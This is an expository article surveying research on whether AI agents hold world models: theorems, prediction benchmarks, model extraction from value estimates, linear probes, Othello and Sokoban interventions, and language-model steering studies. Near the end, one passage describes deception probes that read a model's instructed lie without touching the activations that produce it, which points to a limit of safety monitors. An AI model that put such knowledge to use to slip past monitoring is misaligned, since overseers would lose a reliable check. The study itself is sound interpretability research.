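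The theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues still holds if the agent occasionally fails. Suppose an agent handles tasks up to depth 100, and its chance of success falls more than 0.2 short of the best possible on at most 1% of them. Then the chance that a recovered transition probability is wrong by more than about 0.11 is below 1 in 2,000. But the theorem assumes that failing one task doesn't make failing another more likely. A coding agent that misunderstands a build tool violates this assumption, because it will fail at every task that involves the tool.

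Nayebi's bets are easier to arrange. An evaluator could stop the agent just before it runs a test suite and ask it to bet on whether the tests will pass. A low average regret would show that the agent's choices carry information about the results. Nayebi's theorem about memory would add little, because the session transcript already contains every earlier output.

None of these theorems guarantees that an ordinary coding agent has a model of its whole environment. The agent may still have one, but the evidence has to come from examining the agent.

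### Asking for predictions

The most direct test is to have the agent's language model predict what a command will do. The Qwen Team built a benchmark of 2,170 cases from real agent sessions. In each case, a model reads the history and the next action, then predicts the output. A second language model compares the prediction with the real output and gives a score out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 53.69 on terminal sessions and 66.29 on software engineering. A Qwen model that the team trained specifically to predict environments scored 57.73 and 68.49.

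The judge requires an exact match only where the history determines the output, and accepts any plausible version number for software that was already installed, so these scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy had the lowest score of the five criteria.

Scores like these support the claim that a model has information about how commands behave. They don't show that an agent makes such predictions while it works. The Qwen Team found that training a model to predict environments improved its later performance as an agent on seven benchmarks, which suggests that the ability is useful. Their paper cites Richens and colleagues as proving that general-purpose agents need world models, but the agents in these sessions don't meet that theorem's conditions.

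In Khetarpal and colleagues' planning experiments, a language model predicted how a simulated robot arm's moves would rearrange coloured blocks. With five blocks, the planner earned an average reward of 0.79 when it considered every action and 1.56 when the language model first listed the feasible ones. With seven blocks, the averages were −0.84 and 0.21. Each average comes from only four runs. The predictions were therefore good enough for planning over a limited range of actions, which again supports only an information claim.

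### Working backwards from value estimates

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a value for each action, which is the expected total future reward after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher and colleagues recover a model of the environment from these estimates.

Different environments can produce the same values. In a maze with one exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. If two squares are both five steps away, a tester can't tell from the values which of them a door leads to.

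The problem is worse when an action's result depends on chance. Suppose that oiling a faulty machine can leave it running, still faulty, or jammed, and that the agent has two goals. The table shows the value of each result under each goal, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards.

| Result | Goal: get it running | Goal: lock it for inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
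| Running | 10 | 2 |
| Still faulty | 4 | 5 |
| Jammed | 1 | 8 |

If the three results have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, oiling is worth 3 + 2.4 + 0.1 = 5.5 under the running goal. It would also be worth 5.5 if it left the machine running half the time and jammed the other half. The inspection goal distinguishes the two cases, because under that goal oiling is worth 4.4 in the real environment and 5 in the alternative.

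The Bellman equation states this relation in general:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) M(s′, g).

Here Q is the value of action a in state s under goal g, M is the value of the next state s′ under that goal, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Q-learning, a standard training method, takes the environment as given and adjusts Q until the two sides agree. Letcher and colleagues' P-learning instead holds the agent's Q fixed and adjusts the probabilities P. In the example, it might start by guessing that all three results are equally likely, which would make oiling worth 5 under either goal. That is too low for the running goal and too high for the inspection goal, so the method shifts probability from jamming to running. It continues until both values match, which happens only at the true probabilities.

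With too few goals, many models match the agent's values, and P-learning returns one close to its starting guess. An investigator who starts with a good guess could then extract a good model from an agent whose values contain little information.

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough. If the environment is deterministic, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, because each next state then has a different value. If it is random, as many goals as states may be needed, and extra time horizons or policies can't generally replace extra goals. But if an action has only N possible results and the investigator knows which they are, N − 1 goals are enough, as with the three results and two goals above.

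They tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells. They extracted a model from each agent and used it to plan routes to two goals that the agent had never trained on.

| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Performance on new goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | Always goes the chosen way | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Veers to one side half the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
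| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the single goal came with a random penalty for each cell, between zero and the full reward for reaching the goal, which made the cells easier to tell apart. In the windy version, the researchers gave the extraction method the constraint that a move could end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. The teleporting result is more surprising, because the theorem would have required 68 goals.

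Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has infinitely many states. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to any of four positions. The value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is probably because training makes each estimate agree with the estimate for the next state, so the estimates can be consistent with each other under the true dynamics even when they are wrong about the reward.

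The researchers could also make the joints turn at a chosen speed by planning inside the extracted model, although the agent had trained only on positions. This separates the information claim from the use claim. The agent's values contained enough information to control speed, but the agent itself only picked the action with the highest value for one of its four goals.

They then compared 42 network sizes, with ten agents of each. The rank correlation between an agent's reward and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so the agents that performed better almost always had more accurate models. However, network size also affected how much the agents could learn in general, so it could have improved both measures without either causing the other.

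Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One was trained on positions and the other on speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives encode similar models. But the shared errors could also come from the extraction, which used the same kind of small network for both agents and started from the guess that the car hardly moves.

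P-learning doesn't yet cover hidden states, and it needs value estimates, which a language model that only outputs text doesn't provide. Investigators therefore have to examine the activations of a coding agent.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves in 2022. A probe could recover the board from the network's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves also changed. This is evidence that the network stores the board and makes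 some use of it, but later studies found that it also relied on brittle rules of thumb.

A successful probe can mislead if it is powerful enough to compute the answer itself, which is why probes are kept simple. The usual control is to train an identical probe on shuffled labels, where any success must come from the probe's own capacity. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, also uses this control.

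*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much the shuffled-label control can matter. The researchers tried to read the answers to 12 tasks from the activations of six language models. For a task about object colours, the correct answer was among the probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time. With shuffled labels, the figure was 88% to 99%. Without the control, the researchers would have reported that all six models represented the colours.

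Information may also pass through the network unchanged. A probe on a coding agent could detect that the last test failed by picking up the word "FAILED" in the test output. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li and colleagues give a subtler example. Floris Takens proved that measuring a single quantity at 2n + 1 successive moments is usually enough to reconstruct the full state of a system with n variables. A probe could therefore find the system's full state in a network that had only copied these measurements from its input. Training the same probe on the raw input would reveal this.

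### Testing a model on new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network without using probes. They train it further on a small amount of data for a new task, then examine its predictions for other inputs. If the network has a model of the underlying state, those predictions should depend on that state.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the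 true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

Some of this failure is unsurprising, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. A network could therefore predict orbits very well without storing the planet's mass, even though the force law includes it. But three of the five laws also left out distance, even though the network had the positions in its input.

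Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, giving each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. They measured how consistently a network gave the same answer to different move lists that led to the same board, and how well it distinguished different boards. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards told apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
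| Untrained transformer | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mamba (a recurrent design) trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Untrained Mamba | 0.30 | 0.93 |

At least about 90% of the trained networks' preferred moves were legal, but training gave the transformer no advantage on either measure. Training had required the networks to distinguish only the legal next moves, and they tended to confuse boards that allowed the same ones.

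These results count against the assumption that a network will apply a stored model to whatever task comes next. An alignment argument that moves from good performance in training to competent behaviour in new situations often relies on that assumption. The results don't refute the weaker claim that the network stores a model, since probes do find a representation of the board in networks of this kind.

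### Changing a plan

The most thorough evidence for a use claim comes from an agent with no built-in model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead.

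The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, so the network had computed these directions. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start.

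The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, for changes to each of the network's three layers.

| Layer | Longer walk | Random change | Longer push | Random change |
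| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This shows that the represented routes guide the agent's behaviour. It doesn't by itself show that the agent chose them by predicting their results, because an agent following a stored list of moves would also change course if someone edited the list. As evidence of prediction, Bush and colleagues give examples in which the agent starts to form a blocked route and then replaces it, and they point to the improvement with extra thinking time. Taken together, the evidence supports the use claim well for this agent. However, Sokoban is fully visible and involves no chance, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

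### Interventions on language models

Interventions on language models have had weaker or more conditional effects. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests a model that reads a random walk through a network of points and has to continue it. The researchers find the part of the activations that represents the network's layout, delete it, and measure how much the predictions worsen. They compare this with deleting an unrelated part of the same size, since almost any damage will hurt predictions somewhat. As the title indicates, the model uses the layout when the prompt contains worked examples, so a model can store a representation in two situations and use it in only one.

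Changing a model's posterior over hidden states may also change a separate representation of the next word, because the posterior largely determines which word the model should expect. Any effect on the output could then come entirely from that separate representation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore also tests changes to the posterior that leave the next-word prediction the same, and reports that they still have a distinctive effect on the model's later representations.

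*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures how strongly a model's beliefs influence its actions in games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. The researchers changed a model's represented belief about an opponent's card, then compared its actions with those it took when the opponent really held that card. By that standard, the changed belief had only a weak influence. They conclude that there is a path from beliefs to actions but that the models underuse it.

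Changing one of a coding agent's commands changes everything the agent sees afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about games between agents and recommends replaying the whole interaction after each intervention rather than measuring one altered choice.

The difference between activations that a probe can read and activations that drive behaviour matters most for safety monitors. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes on models instructed to answer truthfully or deceptively. These probes can read the answer that the instructions call for, but the activations they read need not be the ones that produce a lie. Such a probe might still work as an alarm, but developers couldn't count on stopping the lie by suppressing what it detects.

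### Knowledge behind poor performance

A system can also represent more than its behaviour suggests. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three fairly small language models as agents. In one task, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The models reached the goal in 13% to 58% of attempts and often moved back and forth between the same cells.

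The researchers trained linear probes to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. They then compared the probe's first choice with the model's actual move:

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% or less |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 1.8% or less |
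| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 1.8% or less |

In a simulated web shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%. Someone who judged these models by their choices would greatly underestimate the information in their activations. The results support the claim that the models store this information, but the claim that they use it fails for many of the same decisions.

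The probe ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle made the direct route wrong, so it wasn't just measuring straight-line progress. But the activations also contained the map of the cells seen so far, and the probe may have calculated part of the ranking from that map itself. Training an equally simple probe on the map alone would show how much of the ranking a probe can calculate this way.

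When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the models' choices changed little and inconsistently. They then derived another direction from how activations naturally differ between good and bad options. Pushing along this one had a more consistent effect, and a controller that used it raised the largest model's average score in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. From the first attempt alone, they might have concluded that the represented values barely influenced the choices.

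A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that in five of 72 combinations of model and task, no decoder the researchers tried could read the answer, even though adding a vector to the activations made the model perform the task.
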